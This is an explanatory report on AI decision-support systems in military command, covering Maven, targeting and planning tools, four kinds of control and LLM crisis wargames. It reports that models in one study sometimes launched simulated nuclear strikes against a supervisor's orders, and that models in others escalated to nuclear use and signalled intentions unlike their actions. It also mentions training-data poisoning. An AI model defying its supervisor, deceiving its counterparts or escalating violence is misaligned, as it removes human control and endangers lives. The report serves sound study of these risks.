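# AI advisers in military command: capability, delegation, loyalty and control

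## What an AI adviser in a command is

An AI adviser in a military command is an AI system that provides information, proposes options or ranks them for a person with the authority to decide. It may condense a night's intelligence reports into a page, draft a plan for moving ammunition, or list the targets that a headquarters could strike tomorrow. Armed forces have used computers for such work since the 1970s. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) says that the early systems relied on intricate handwritten decision trees, while recent ones rely on machine learning, in which software learns patterns from large amounts of data. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) lists Ukraine's Delta, Israel's Gospel and Lavender, and the United States' Maven Smart System as current examples.

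This software is usually called an AI decision support system (AI-DSS). It uses several AI tools to gather data, produce information and options, and help carry out decisions. One of these tools may be a large language model (LLM), an AI model trained on large amounts of text that answers questions and drafts documents in ordinary language. Another may be an AI agent, which uses software tools to carry out a series of steps without a prompt for each one.

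Any adviser, human or machine, has a principal, the person or body it ought to act for. A staff officer's principal is the commander, who answers to a government. For software, the possible principals include the officer using it, the commander, the state that bought it and the company that built it. Saying that software is loyal to one of them means only that it follows that party's instructions and serves that party's interests when they conflict with those of the others.

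### The commander and the staff

A commander decides what a force will try to achieve, how it will do so, who gets the scarce aircraft and ammunition, and how much risk to accept. The staff does most of the preparation for those decisions. *ADP 5-0* (2012), a since-replaced edition of the US Army's planning doctrine, gives the commander the job of driving the whole process and the staff the job of helping the commander understand the situation, make decisions and carry them out. Each staff officer has a field, such as intelligence, artillery or supply. According to a handbook from the Center for Army Lessons Learned, which gathers experience from Army exercises and operations, these officers should seek out information in their fields, work out what it means for the options under study, and make recommendations. A recommendation has no force until the commander adopts it. It then becomes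 an order and passes down the chain of command, the line of authority that also determines who is responsible for the result.

US Army staffs plan operations using a set procedure called the military decision-making process. *Military Decision-Making Process* (Kuczynski, 2023) describes its purpose as creating the conditions in which commanders can make effective decisions. The staff begins with the mission, the intelligence on the enemy and the forces at hand. It develops courses of action, each a complete option for reaching the objective, and tests them in a wargame, where officers play through the moves and the enemy's likely replies. The commander approves one, often with changes. A warning order then lets subordinate units start preparing, an operation order sets out the full plan, and fragmentary orders amend it as events require.

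In a real campaign these steps overlap. *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III* (Harrell, 2026; LSCO stands for large-scale combat operations) describes a division headquarters in which one cell controls the current fight, another prepares the next, and a plans cell works on what comes after. Harrell's example is the US 9th Infantry Division, which within ten days in June 1944 landed in Normandy, passed through another division's lines, crossed the Douve River and turned north to attack Cherbourg. Under today's organisation, one cell would have run the passage through the lines while another finished the orders for the river crossing and the planners prepared the attacks beyond it. The plans cell works out what the division needs on each day, and the cell preparing the next fight turns that into a schedule in blocks of two or four hours.

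The Army authorises only nine people for this work in a division's plans cell and five in the cell that prepares the next fight. Harrell also reports that divisions in exercises typically go from outlining a course of action to choosing targets without wargaming it first. Software that drafts options faster would not fix this by itself, and might leave the same few officers with more options to test.

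### One report through the six functions

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. They find no single clean definition of an AI decision support system (AI-DSS) in the literature, so they define it by six functions: ingest, generate, enable, automate, share and interface. A constructed example, based on their case of ammunition supply, illustrates each function. An artillery battalion's logistics status report shows that it has fired twice as many shells as planners forecast and will run out in thirty hours. At present, officers chase such figures by voice, email and chat and copy them into spreadsheets, and the reports have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate.

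An AI-DSS would *ingest* the report and connect it with data it already holds on the battalion's position, the targets planned for its guns, the stock at each depot and the state of the roads. It would then *generate* information to suit each user's job. The logistics planner would get a warning that this battalion is the most likely to run short, with options for resupplying it. The officer who directs artillery fire might instead get a suggestion to give tomorrow's targets to a neighbouring unit that still has shells. The *enable* function lets users build their own displays and rearrange the work. The planner might put the shortage on a map of usable roads and have the transport unit check the route while the depot checks its stock.

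If the commander picks one of the options, the system would *automate* the steps that follow, drafting the ammunition order and the fragmentary order that sends the trucks. It would *share* the relevant part of the picture with other headquarters, leaving out what allies aren't allowed to see and shortening the rest for units with poor connections. It would also *interface* with other military software, passing the new figures into the artillery and logistics systems so that nobody has to retype them.

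No such system exists yet for ammunition. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco propose one, and they expect getting access to data to be harder than writing the software. Maven already does a comparable job for artillery targets, transmitting fire orders to the guns once a human has approved them.

The example also shows how an error would spread. If a clerk in the battalion enters 200 shells instead of 2,000, the planner's warning, the artillery officer's suggestion, the draft order and the ally's summary will all contain the mistake. Their agreement will look like confirmation, although all four rely on the same entry. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that users may assume the system has already cross-checked everything and stop doing so themselves.

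Some parts of a staff's work suit software better than others. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think software is ideal for assigning aircraft to missions in the 72-hour cycle that American headquarters use to plan air strikes. Parcel companies solve this kind of problem daily on a large scale. They do not expect software to choose weapons and plan a mission's tactics reliably, and they leave that to experienced people. A separate CSET report distinguishes predictions based on physical laws from predictions about people. Software can estimate how long a convoy will need on a given road, but the enemy's next move stays uncertain however much data the system has.

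### Why the type of system matters

Wood and colleagues want people in these debates to avoid the word "AI" as far as possible and name the system they mean, because a criticism of one type often doesn't apply to another. This is true even among systems that process intelligence. One concern about Clearview AI's face-recognition software is whether it produces false matches, and for whom. People's appearance is hardly relevant to Primer's software, which translates and summarises intercepted Russian speech, but that software may flag a harmless local expression as suspicious.

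On this view, "AI adviser" names a role in a headquarters that quite different technologies can fill. An autonomous weapon has a different role, which is to select and engage targets without human input at that moment. Such weapons, including some missiles that home in on radars, have existed for decades. Wood and colleagues hold that the problems of the more limited ones mostly concern whether they work reliably. The maker of South Korea's Cheongeom anti-tank missile, for example, advertises an algorithm trained on more than 800,000 image frames. Wood and colleagues convert this into less than ten hours of film and ask whether that is enough. The conversion is rough, since well-chosen stills vary far more than consecutive frames of film. An adviser can also be unreliable, but an equal concern is that the person reading its output may let it make a judgment that he or she ought to make.

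A simulation works in an artificial world. In the Gamebreaker programme, the US military's research agency DARPA used AI systems to look for exploitable flaws in commercial games such as *StarCraft II*, hoping to discover strategies that commanders would overlook. The result is a lesson about tactics that officers can take weeks to examine. If a headquarters fed current enemy positions into the same simulator and briefed the commander on the result, the simulator would become part of an adviser.

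An office chatbot is harder to distinguish from an AI adviser. Wood and colleagues are fairly relaxed about GAMECHANGER, a Pentagon tool that searches the department's policy documents, because it mostly retrieves text and writes little of its own. They worry more about LLMs that rewrite rules or draft reports. These models can replace a legal term with a near-synonym that has a different legal meaning, and a soldier who follows the new wording may break the rule. The same model that tidies an email will also produce a course of action if an officer asks for one, so whether it is giving clerical help or military advice depends on how it is used.

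### Where advice ends

One way to locate the boundary between an adviser and a decider is to ask what happens if the human being does nothing.

A system that summarises reports neither takes nor proposes action, so it is clearly an adviser. It still has influence, because a commander cannot weigh what the summary omits, and an omission is harder to notice than a bad recommendation. Wood and colleagues treat intelligence processing as less fraught than target recommendation because of what each output leads to, though they concede that both can make exactly the same mistakes.

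A system that ranks targets is also an adviser in form. Lavender, as Wood and colleagues describe it from press interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts, gives each person in its database a risk score that draws on phone and messaging patterns, social media connections and frequent changes of address. It flags the people with the highest scores for possible lethal action. Israel maintains that a human operator must always approve a strike, so by this account no strike takes place if the operator does nothing. Whether the operator really decides depends on how long he has, whether he sees the evidence behind the score, and whether he ever turns a target down. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, can lead an operator to approve strikes while using little judgment of his own.

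A single setting can determine whether a system is an adviser. Suppose a system picks a target, drafts the fire order and shows a sixty-second countdown, then transmits the order at zero unless the officer presses stop. If the officer is on the telephone, the order goes out. The officer can only veto the system's decision, so the system is no longer an adviser, even if its analysis is identical to that of a version that waits for approval. It isn't necessarily an autonomous weapon either, because a human gun crew may receive the order and can still refuse to fire. If the order goes to an unmanned launcher, that last check disappears, and whether a chance to press stop amounts to human input is disputed.

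The line between advising and deciding still holds when there is good reason to let a machine act without approval. Commanders have always delegated, handing a task or choice to another while still answering for it, and they often do so through standing orders that take effect unless someone intervenes. In the 1980s the United States fielded the Patriot and Aegis air defence systems, which could engage incoming missiles and aircraft automatically once operators had switched that mode on. When a missile is seconds away, waiting for approval may mean being hit. Leaving the decision to a machine can therefore be reasonable, but the machine is then doing more than advising, because the commander made the decision earlier, about a class of situations, without seeing the one that arose.

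### Four kinds of control

People who argue over whether a military AI system is "under control" are often talking about different things. Control generally means the ability to know what a system is doing, overrule it, change it and do without it. No one person or institution has all these abilities. For example, a corps headquarters might use a target-ranking system that a private company built and maintains.

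The officer at the screen can ask for the evidence behind a recommendation, reject the target or demand another. This is what most people mean by human control, but it covers only the output in front of him, and he cannot change how the system ranks targets.

The state's control over the supplier depends on contracts, access to the software, and whether a substitute exists. If the company changes or withdraws the model, the officer's right to reject a target is of little use, because the next list of targets may be based on different criteria or may not arrive at all.

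The law controls commanders by giving them duties and penalizing breaches. According to Wood and colleagues, commanders are bound by international law, national law and sometimes the local law around a base, as well as by government policy and military doctrine. These rules apply whatever the software recommends. They do not change the software's ranking, and an inquiry may establish only after a strike that the commander should not have relied on it.

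Finally, the developer has only partial control over what the model learns. It chooses the data and the training method, but the model may pick up things the developer did not choose. Nearly all LLMs learn partly from the public internet, where an adversary can plant material, and Wood and colleagues cite research in which as few as 250 poisoned items were enough to compromise a model. Even without an adversary, systems that learn by playing millions of simulated battles find strategies that no human had considered and that people may be unable to explain.

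Doing well on one of these does not ensure doing well on the others. A state that builds its system in a ministry laboratory does not depend on an outside supplier, but its engineers face the same risk of poisoned data. An officer may check every target carefully while using a system that a company can switch off. A law may require human approval for each strike even though the officer has only ten seconds to give it.

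A more capable adviser can let a headquarters take in more information and act on it faster, with fewer people. It can also leave fewer people who can check the advice, correct it or work without the adviser.

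## What the systems in use do and what they have gained

The Maven Smart System is the best-known AI decision support system in American use. The software company Palantir builds it for the Pentagon, and commanders relied on it during Operation Epic Fury, the American war on Iran that began in February 2026. Officials credit it with saving large amounts of time and labour. Most of their figures come from people who run or sell the system, and variously measure hours spent, staff needed or targets struck. Very few measure whether a commander received better advice.

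### From sensor data to a strike order

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, has published a detailed account of how Maven works, *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* It draws on official demonstrations, press reports and unpublished Palantir documents.

Maven starts by putting drone video, radar, intercepted signals, written reports and other material on one map. In 2024 the version at Central Command, the American headquarters for the Middle East, drew on 179 sources. Before Maven, analysts consulted separate systems and sometimes carried printouts between them. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed the project, estimates that analysts spent 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analysing it.

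Next, computer-vision software, which recognises objects in images, draws a yellow box around anything that may be a target, and an analyst confirms or corrects the label. Some sifting is unavoidable. The satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to look through a single day of its images. But the software therefore largely determines what analysts look at, and they may never see a launcher that it fails to box.

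When the user selects a target, Maven lists the aircraft or other weapons that could strike it and ranks them by criteria such as distance, fuel and time to strike. This proposed action is much narrower than a course of action, because the decision to strike the target is assumed and only the choice of weapon is left open. The request then goes up the chain of command. Once a commander approves it, Maven sends the order to the firing unit, and the user can watch the result on the same screen and file a damage assessment.

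Maven later added large language models, which Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, says help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions, develop courses of action and find patterns across thousands of detections. The model used was Anthropic's Claude, which the Pentagon has since told its suppliers to remove. In Palantir's 2023 demonstration, an analyst asked an assistant about the battlefield, received several courses of action and advanced one of them from the same window, but these were features Palantir still planned to build. There is therefore much stronger public evidence that Maven finds and matches targets than that it helps commanders choose between plans.

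### How software would draft a whole plan

*Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) sets out how a system could go from a mission to a recommended plan by following the steps a human staff would take. Park is an officer in South Korea's defence ministry and Kim works for its defence research agency.

An LLM reads the order from higher headquarters and extracts the assigned tasks, the purpose and the constraints. It also suggests tasks that the order implies. If the order is to seize a hill, for example, the unit may first have to secure the road leading to it.

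Meanwhile, other software builds a picture of the enemy. It layers rivers, roads, high ground and weather on a map. A model that has learned the enemy's doctrine then places units according to that doctrine, with command posts on high ground along the main axis of attack and artillery behind ridges. It adjusts these positions to fit the real terrain, and again when sensors find actual units. The map shows observed units in solid lines and inferred ones in dashed lines.

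In Park and colleagues' example, a battalion has to take a hill and a road. Ridges across its path help the defenders, while the road runs in the direction of the advance. The enemy has two companies and a platoon forward and a weaker company behind them. The system uses the routes, enemy positions and available forces to generate several courses of action. It tests each one against the enemy's most likely plan in a simulated wargame, then compares them by probability of success, expected losses and reliability. It shows the commander the preferred option and explains where in the operation its advantages arise.

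Park and colleagues believe that current AI can generate all possible options in such a case, but they report no experiment and leave validation to future work. Taken literally, the claim can't be right, because even one battalion can move in more ways than a program could list. It is more reasonable to hope for a useful range of options.

The dashed lines seem the weakest part of the design. If the model places an unseen artillery battery behind the wrong ridge, the wargame will favour a route that avoids this ridge, and the commander will receive a probability of success that depends on a guess made two steps earlier. An enemy who knew about the system could cause such errors by departing from his doctrine. Park and colleagues acknowledge that a poor reading of the enemy leads to poor plans, and they want the system to explain each step, but the explanation helps only if somebody has time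 to trace the recommendation back to the map.

The US Air Force has tested a narrower kind of planning tool in its DASH experiments. The second, in 2025, involved planning attacks on a fixed list of targets using only the aircraft and weapons available. Henley (2025), in *Air Force experiments with AI boosts battle management speed accuracy*, reported that the machines took less than ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as teams of people alone. A general involved in the work told Breaking Defense (2025) that the software was about 400 times faster than human staff, but that some of its plans would not have worked. The extra options may therefore be of little benefit if an officer has to go through them to find the ones that aircraft can fly.

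The third experiment measured quality as well as speed. According to initial results published by Nellis Air Force Base, people took around 19 minutes to produce courses of action, 48 percent of which were viable and tactically valid. The software took under a minute, and the best system reached 97 percent.

This is the strongest evidence so far that a machine can draft better options than officers do, but the comparison favours the machines in two ways. It sets the best of several tools against typical human performance. The scenario also combined several services and types of forces, which Air Force training does not usually cover, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). A fairer test would compare a typical tool with planners who had trained for the scenario. The gap would probably shrink, but it is large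 enough that some of it might well remain.

### From a poor first trial to 100,000 users

Maven's history helps explain why it spread when so much military software does not. Lawfare traces it to Afghanistan in 2011, where Cukor helped American forces start using Palantir's data software. The software gained 250 users in eight weeks and, by combining records, revealed that American troops had raided one location at least 20 times. Cukor later moved to the Pentagon and proposed using AI to analyse drone video, and Project Maven began in 2017. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took over as the main company.

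The XVIII Airborne Corps, an Army headquarters that deploys at short notice, first tried the Maven Smart System in August 2020. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco recount that the test did not go especially well. The corps continued with a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, which began with simulations and ended with units firing live rounds at practice targets. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024) describes a 90-day cycle in which engineers changed the software, soldiers used it in an exercise, and the engineers changed it again. When an image-recognition algorithm got worse as the weather shifted, the soldiers noticed and worked with the developers to improve it. At least 21 companies took part. By 2022 Maven was central to the corps's targeting.

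The head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency said in May 2025 that Maven had 20,000 active users. By early 2026 every combatant command, the top-level American headquarters for a region or function, had licences. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said that about 50,000 people used Maven in January 2026 and more than 100,000 in September (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Palantir has claimed that the user base doubles every six months. Based on the official figures, growth matched that pace up to January and appears to have been slightly slower since, even during a war.

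In a March 2026 memo, reported in Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026), the Pentagon directed that Maven become a program of record, which gives it a regular place in the budget. The budget request for fiscal year 2027 includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a companion system.

A user count shows little about what people do with the software. Terrill, in *Military Times*, reports that about 5,500 Marines used Maven in one month before a training summit in August, and that the Marine Corps had replaced manual filing of situation reports with a Maven application. A Marine who files a routine report there counts as a user, as does an officer choosing targets. In October the Corps extended access to all its commands, including the reserves.

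Maven has expanded beyond targeting into logistics, readiness, supply chains and budgeting. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, says it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). This probably saves a lot of retyping, but it also makes Maven harder to do without, because a headquarters that has given up its older programs cannot easily return to them if Maven fails.

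Agent Network uses AI agents to look for developments before anyone asks. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* describes agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options within seconds. The Pentagon is developing Agent Network with the American commands for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe, using software from Palantir and a newer company, Lumbra. The Pentagon says the system does not select or strike targets autonomously.

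That assurance covers the end of the process. Before then, the agent scans thousands of reports and picks out those it judges to describe critical developments, and the commander gets options only for those. Suppose fuel trucks move towards a border on the same night as a naval exercise, and the agent presents options only for the exercise. The commander keeps full formal authority to decide but never considers the trucks. Human staffs miss things too, and an agent that runs continuously may miss fewer. The announcement promises rigorous testing during development and fielding but gives no results.

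The Pentagon's chatbot platform, GenAI.mil, gives staff access to commercial LLMs from Google, OpenAI and xAI. Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*, describes it as the department's central AI portal. The department is also moving GAMECHANGER, its tool for searching policy documents, to GenAI.mil. Cameron Stanley's reason for the move is that more people will be able to reach the tool easily (Smith, 2026, *CDAO to Move GAMECHANGER Policy Search Tool Onto GenAI.mil*).

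Some officers already use chatbots for more than paperwork. Major General William Taylor, who serves in South Korea, told journalists that he uses them for weekly reports, analysis and modelling decisions, according to heise's *AI in the US Military*. Modelling decisions is close to what a staff does for its commander. The Pentagon warns that such models can give wrong answers and disclose sensitive data.

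### Twenty people instead of two thousand

Maven's supporters most often cite a comparison with the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Probasco reports that the XVIII Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of that war's targeting cell, which many regard as the most efficient in American history. The corps did so with roughly 20 people, while the 2003 cell had more than 2,000.

Her research team interviewed people involved in Maven between June 2023 and February 2024 and watched one exercise in June 2023. Because the system was in operational use, she omitted its details and published no timings, error rates or lists of the jobs the two groups did. Later accounts, including those of CSIS and of Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, repeat her figure without adding independent measurements.

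The comparison is between an exercise and a war. It also spans two decades in which satellites, networks and ordinary office software all improved, so Maven cannot account for the whole difference. The headcounts may not be comparable either, because the 20 are the members of the cell, while the 2,000 are all the people whose work the earlier cell could draw on. If the 2003 count includes the people who gathered and interpreted images, a fair count for Maven might include the engineers who trained the image-recognition software and the contractors who kept it running.

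Even so, a large saving in labour is easy to believe, because much of the old work was copying data between systems, which software does well. A cut from 2,000 people to 200 would still be remarkable. But Probasco's claim is only about labour. She says that the smaller team matched the larger one's performance, not that it chose better targets.

Army leaders want to go further and make 1,000 good targeting decisions in an hour, including decisions to reject a target. Nobody has reported achieving this. If 20 people shared the decisions equally and each decision needed only one of them, each person would have 72 seconds per decision. A headquarters can use the labour it saves to examine each target for longer or to get through many more targets, and the leaders' aim suggests that it might go towards more targets.

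#### The Iran figures

The largest reported target counts come from the war in Iran. CSIS writes that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before. Terrill cites defence officials who say they used it to identify and bomb more than 2,000 in the first 96 hours. Stanley, in Harper's report, gives a figure of 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day.

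If these figures are consistent, nearly half the strikes of the first four days took place on the first day, as one would expect when an air campaign opens with a target list prepared in advance. Maven may have helped to build the list, but the pace of the first day also depended on how long planners had been working on it and how many aircraft and missiles were within reach. Isolating Maven's contribution would require a comparison with a similar campaign fought by similar forces without it. CSIS does not say which earlier campaign it used as the baseline for its tenfold increase.

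A count of targets struck also does not show how many were the right ones. A system that doubled both strikes and mistaken strikes would look like a success by this measure.

An anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency told the journalist Katrina Manson that LLMs make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. This claim also lacks a stated baseline. Officials told Terrill that Maven processes about six million pages of text a day. Reading that much would take 20,000 people at 300 pages a day each, so no staff could check the work by rereading everything. They would have to rely on samples, or on noticing later that something had gone wrong.

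The Pentagon has not been well placed to settle such questions. In April 2025 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, examined the wider programme for connecting American sensors and headquarters, of which Maven is now a core part. According to CSIS's summary, the GAO found that the Pentagon had no framework to guide the programme, did not track progress towards concrete goals, and had limited awareness of the lessons of its own experiments. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has since announced monthly reporting on the department's leading AI projects, but the Department of War's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* describes metrics of how quickly they deploy, so a project could score well and still give bad advice.

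#### Thirty-three tools in two weeks

The transport command, which moves American troops and cargo around the world, is a more modest and more believable case. Vincent (2026) interviewed its chief data and AI officer, Ryan Samuelson, for *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*. When the war began, the command moved its data scientists from another building onto the operations floor. Operators brought them problems, and Samuelson wanted a first working version within 24 hours. They built about 33 tools in the first two weeks, all within Maven.

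One of the tools read incoming State Department cables for the command's political adviser and summarised those likely to affect transport, such as cables about bases or permission to fly over a country. Another went through the previous day's flights and cargo. Each morning the commander could ask what had happened and see within about 15 seconds how many movements there had been and how many were late. Samuelson says that four or five people used to spend hours on this. If they spent three hours each, the tool saved 12 to 15 hours of labour a day.

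About half of the 33 tools remain in use, according to the news site The Vanguard USA. All the figures come from Samuelson, and the site looked for a second independent report of the tools but found none. Keeping half is not bad for software that people wrote in a day during a war, but 33 is a poor measure of what the command gained, since some 16 of the tools did not last.

The new seating plan may explain as much of the gain as the AI does. Data scientists who can see the operators' screens will build more useful tools than those who work from an email, whatever software they use. Mistakes in the morning summary are also easier to catch than mistakes in the cable tool. If the summary reports six late aircraft and there were nine, a clerk can find the error in the records. But if the cable tool leaves out a message in which a government hints that it may close its airspace, the adviser can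 discover the omission only by reading the cables, which is the work the tool was meant to save. Samuelson reported the time saved but gave no figures for errors or omissions.

### Two gains that CSET expects

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco identify two other tasks, ammunition supply and the planning of air strikes, in which software might save as much labour as the XVIII Airborne Corps reported saving. These gains are projections, since nobody has built a system for either task.

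An artillery unit that receives targets faster also runs out of shells faster, so the delay shifts from targeting to resupply. Maven already holds lists of current and future targets, which planners could use to forecast ammunition demand. The Army is separately developing digital stock reports and tools that plot usable routes. If all of this were in one place, Maven could keep an ammunition order constantly up to date and ready for a commander to release, and it could draft a delivery plan in minutes.

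The air-planning case is more ambitious. The 72-hour cycle for planning air strikes dates from the Vietnam War. One CSET author saw General Tommy Franks grow frustrated in 2003 because dozens of suddenly urgent targets had to wait three or four days. The table shows the planning stages and what software might do in each.

| Stage | Hours before the flying day | What software might do |
|---|---|---|
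| Setting objectives | 72 to 60 | Outside the study |
| Choosing and ranking targets | 60 to 36 | Keep one current target list for every headquarters |
| Choosing weapons and allocating aircraft | 48 to 18 | Gather data on weapons and crews, then draft the allocation |
| Writing and sending orders | 18 to 12 | Write the orders for people to review |

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect faster work on the last three stages of the 72-hour cycle. These stages total 60 hours but span 48, because two of them overlap. The clearest saving is in allocating aircraft, which might take a few hours instead of 12 to 18. The cycle could not become shorter than the time experienced people need to choose weapons and tactics.

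Software might help even more with late changes. The target list closes 36 hours before the flying day, because moving one aircraft to a new target can upset the plans for tankers, escorts and radio frequencies across the whole schedule. Software could work through these effects and show planners several ways to fit the new target in.

One projected gain is fewer mistakes from outdated target lists. Headquarters now keep these lists in spreadsheets, and copies fall out of sync. If new intelligence moves a building from the target list to the list of places that must not be struck, a planner with yesterday's copy may still send an aircraft to bomb it. A single shared list would remove this cause of civilian deaths, but it would also spread a wrong entry to everyone at once.

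The case for both projects relies on a comparison with parcel companies. The comparison is good for the mathematics but weaker for the conditions, because parcel companies don't have to route vans through enemy attacks. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that the Army is still working on routes through contested ground. Parcel companies also know where their vehicles and drivers are, while military data can be scattered. In one of the CSET examples, striking a target requires four missiles of a certain type, and a squadron has two suitable aircraft and two pilots free. The software can't check whether the pilots are qualified to fire that missile, because the record is in the squadron's own files, so somebody still has to call and ask. A Pentagon review described the same problem twenty years ago.

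Even if the data arrives, commanders will have to decide how to use the time they save. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco hope that planners will use some of it to review plans and explore alternatives. They also warn that leaders who see the software work quickly may cut the people and time needed for judgment.

### Other armed forces and civilian cabinets

Other countries are building similar tools, though their governments publish less about the results. Like Maven, Ukraine's Delta and Israel's systems combine intelligence from many sources, mostly to support targeting. China is experimenting with decision support for both tactics and strategy, according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco. These experiments are weaker evidence than a system in daily use, and may reflect what China's armed forces want more than what their commanders already have.

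NATO forces have largely come to Maven through the Americans. Allied officers took part in a Scarlet Dragon exercise in 2023, helped by a feature that restricts what each user sees according to role and clearance. In 2025 the alliance bought a version for its own operational headquarters. A shared system makes it easier for allies to work from the same picture, but they may also share its mistakes, and a second headquarters using the same software is a less independent check.

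Germany has begun on a smaller scale. heise describes an AI laboratory in an electronic warfare battalion, where soldiers and civilian specialists work on evaluating radio traffic and calculating flight routes. Lieutenant General Michael Vetter, who heads the defence ministry's cyber and IT department, warns that attackers may tamper with the data such systems learn from.

In civilian government, the United Arab Emirates has gone furthest in giving an AI adviser a formal role. Its prime minister, Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced in June 2025 that an AI system would become an advisory member of the cabinet from January 2026. The announcement concerned the system's role, so it is not evidence of how good the system's advice is.

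A cabinet's gains would also be hard to measure. A targeting cell does much the same job hundreds of times, so an observer can time it with and without the software and count the errors. A cabinet decides once whether to cut a fuel subsidy, the effects take years to appear, and ministers will disagree about whether they were good. Software might still save officials a lot of reading, much as the cable tool did for the transport command's political adviser.

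## How good machine advice is in crises and war

Suppose an enemy brigade is gathering near a river, and a commander has to decide whether to destroy the only bridge. He could ask an AI adviser where the brigade's vehicles are, whether the brigade will try to cross by Friday, and whether he should destroy the bridge tonight even though his own supply trucks use it. Someone can check the first answer against imagery. The second is a forecast, and he will know by Saturday whether it was right. The third is a recommendation against an opponent who will react, and competent officers may never agree on it. If he destroys the bridge and no attack comes, he won't find out whether he prevented one.

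Maven's best-documented successes are in finding facts. The Air Force's DASH trials come closer to testing recommendations, and the best software in them produced valid plans far more often than people did. But validity is a limited standard, because a feasible and tactically sound plan can still be the one the enemy hopes for.

### Why skill with facts doesn't carry over

Models that advise on war have nothing like the huge sets of correctly labelled images available for training a model to label vehicles. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, point out that researchers have no nuclear exchange between states to study. Models learn instead from published writing, which covers threats and resolve much more than backing down. In public, governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on the enemy believing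 the threat. Officials may doubt such threats in private, but those conversations rarely become training data.

Conventional wars supply more cases, but those cases may not show a pattern. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) cites the historian Lawrence Freedman, who studied command decisions from the Korean War onwards and found no meaningful pattern in them. A model may also repeat a precedent that no longer fits. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes Napoleonic wargames in which the AI player running France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, as Napoleon did, regardless of what was happening in the game.

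Deception makes matters worse. An enemy who knows that the adviser counts fuel trucks can park some where he has no intention of attacking, and the adviser would then make a wrong recommendation from accurate facts.

### The early crisis games

The first experiments used models that developers have long since replaced, so their results are now mostly of historical interest. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five models make decisions for invented countries while another model worked out the consequences of each move. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) reports that all five escalated, sometimes suddenly and without warning. Peaceful moves were still more common than escalatory ones, and violent or nuclear moves were rare.

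*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared models with national-security experts in a US–China wargame without nuclear options. The models' answers could be more aggressive than the experts' and changed with details of the scenario.

Fujimoto and Benz also describe work by Xu and colleagues (2025), who tested twelve newer models, including some that reason at length before answering. The extra reasoning did not remove the dangerous behaviour, and models sometimes launched simulated nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders.

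### Payne's nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) built a longer and more demanding game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played one another as leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War rivals. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played a copy of itself once, making 21 games and 329 turns in total.

Each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's move, announced an intention and separately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored them from −95 to 1,000, with nuclear signalling starting at 125 and the use of tactical nuclear weapons at 450, but the models saw only verbal descriptions.

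Tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95 percent of the games, and 76 percent included threats of a strategic nuclear strike. No model chose any of the eight options that conceded something to the other side. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because a rule simulating accidents escalated its less severe choice. A LessWrong forum post, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, takes its title from that ratio to show how much the accident rule can affect headlines about the study.

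For anyone choosing an adviser, the most useful result is that GPT-5.2 escalated much further in scenarios with a deadline. Without one, it was restrained and lost all four of its games against other models. With one, it won six out of eight, and its median peak escalation rose from 175 to 900. Payne notes that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so the design cannot fully separate the effects of the two. Even so, real crises usually have deadlines, and an evaluator who had tested GPT-5.2 only without them would have called it cautious.

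#### How well the models predicted each other

Payne's games also provide some evidence that the models can forecast well. In the open-ended games, Claude's forecasts of the opponent's next move missed by an average of 85 points, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. Payne considers the models generally accurate, and their written assessments of one another largely matched how each played.

The scale spans more than a thousand points, but its lower steps are close together. Major conventional operations score 80, so an error of 85 points can be the difference between a conventional attack and nuclear signalling.

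The forecasts were worst when an opponent changed its behaviour, so a forecaster with excellent average accuracy can still be wrong on the turn that decides a war. In one 12-turn game, Claude was close to victory on turn 11. GPT-5.2 had not carried out an earlier nuclear threat, and Claude interpreted this as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then made a strategic nuclear threat and won.

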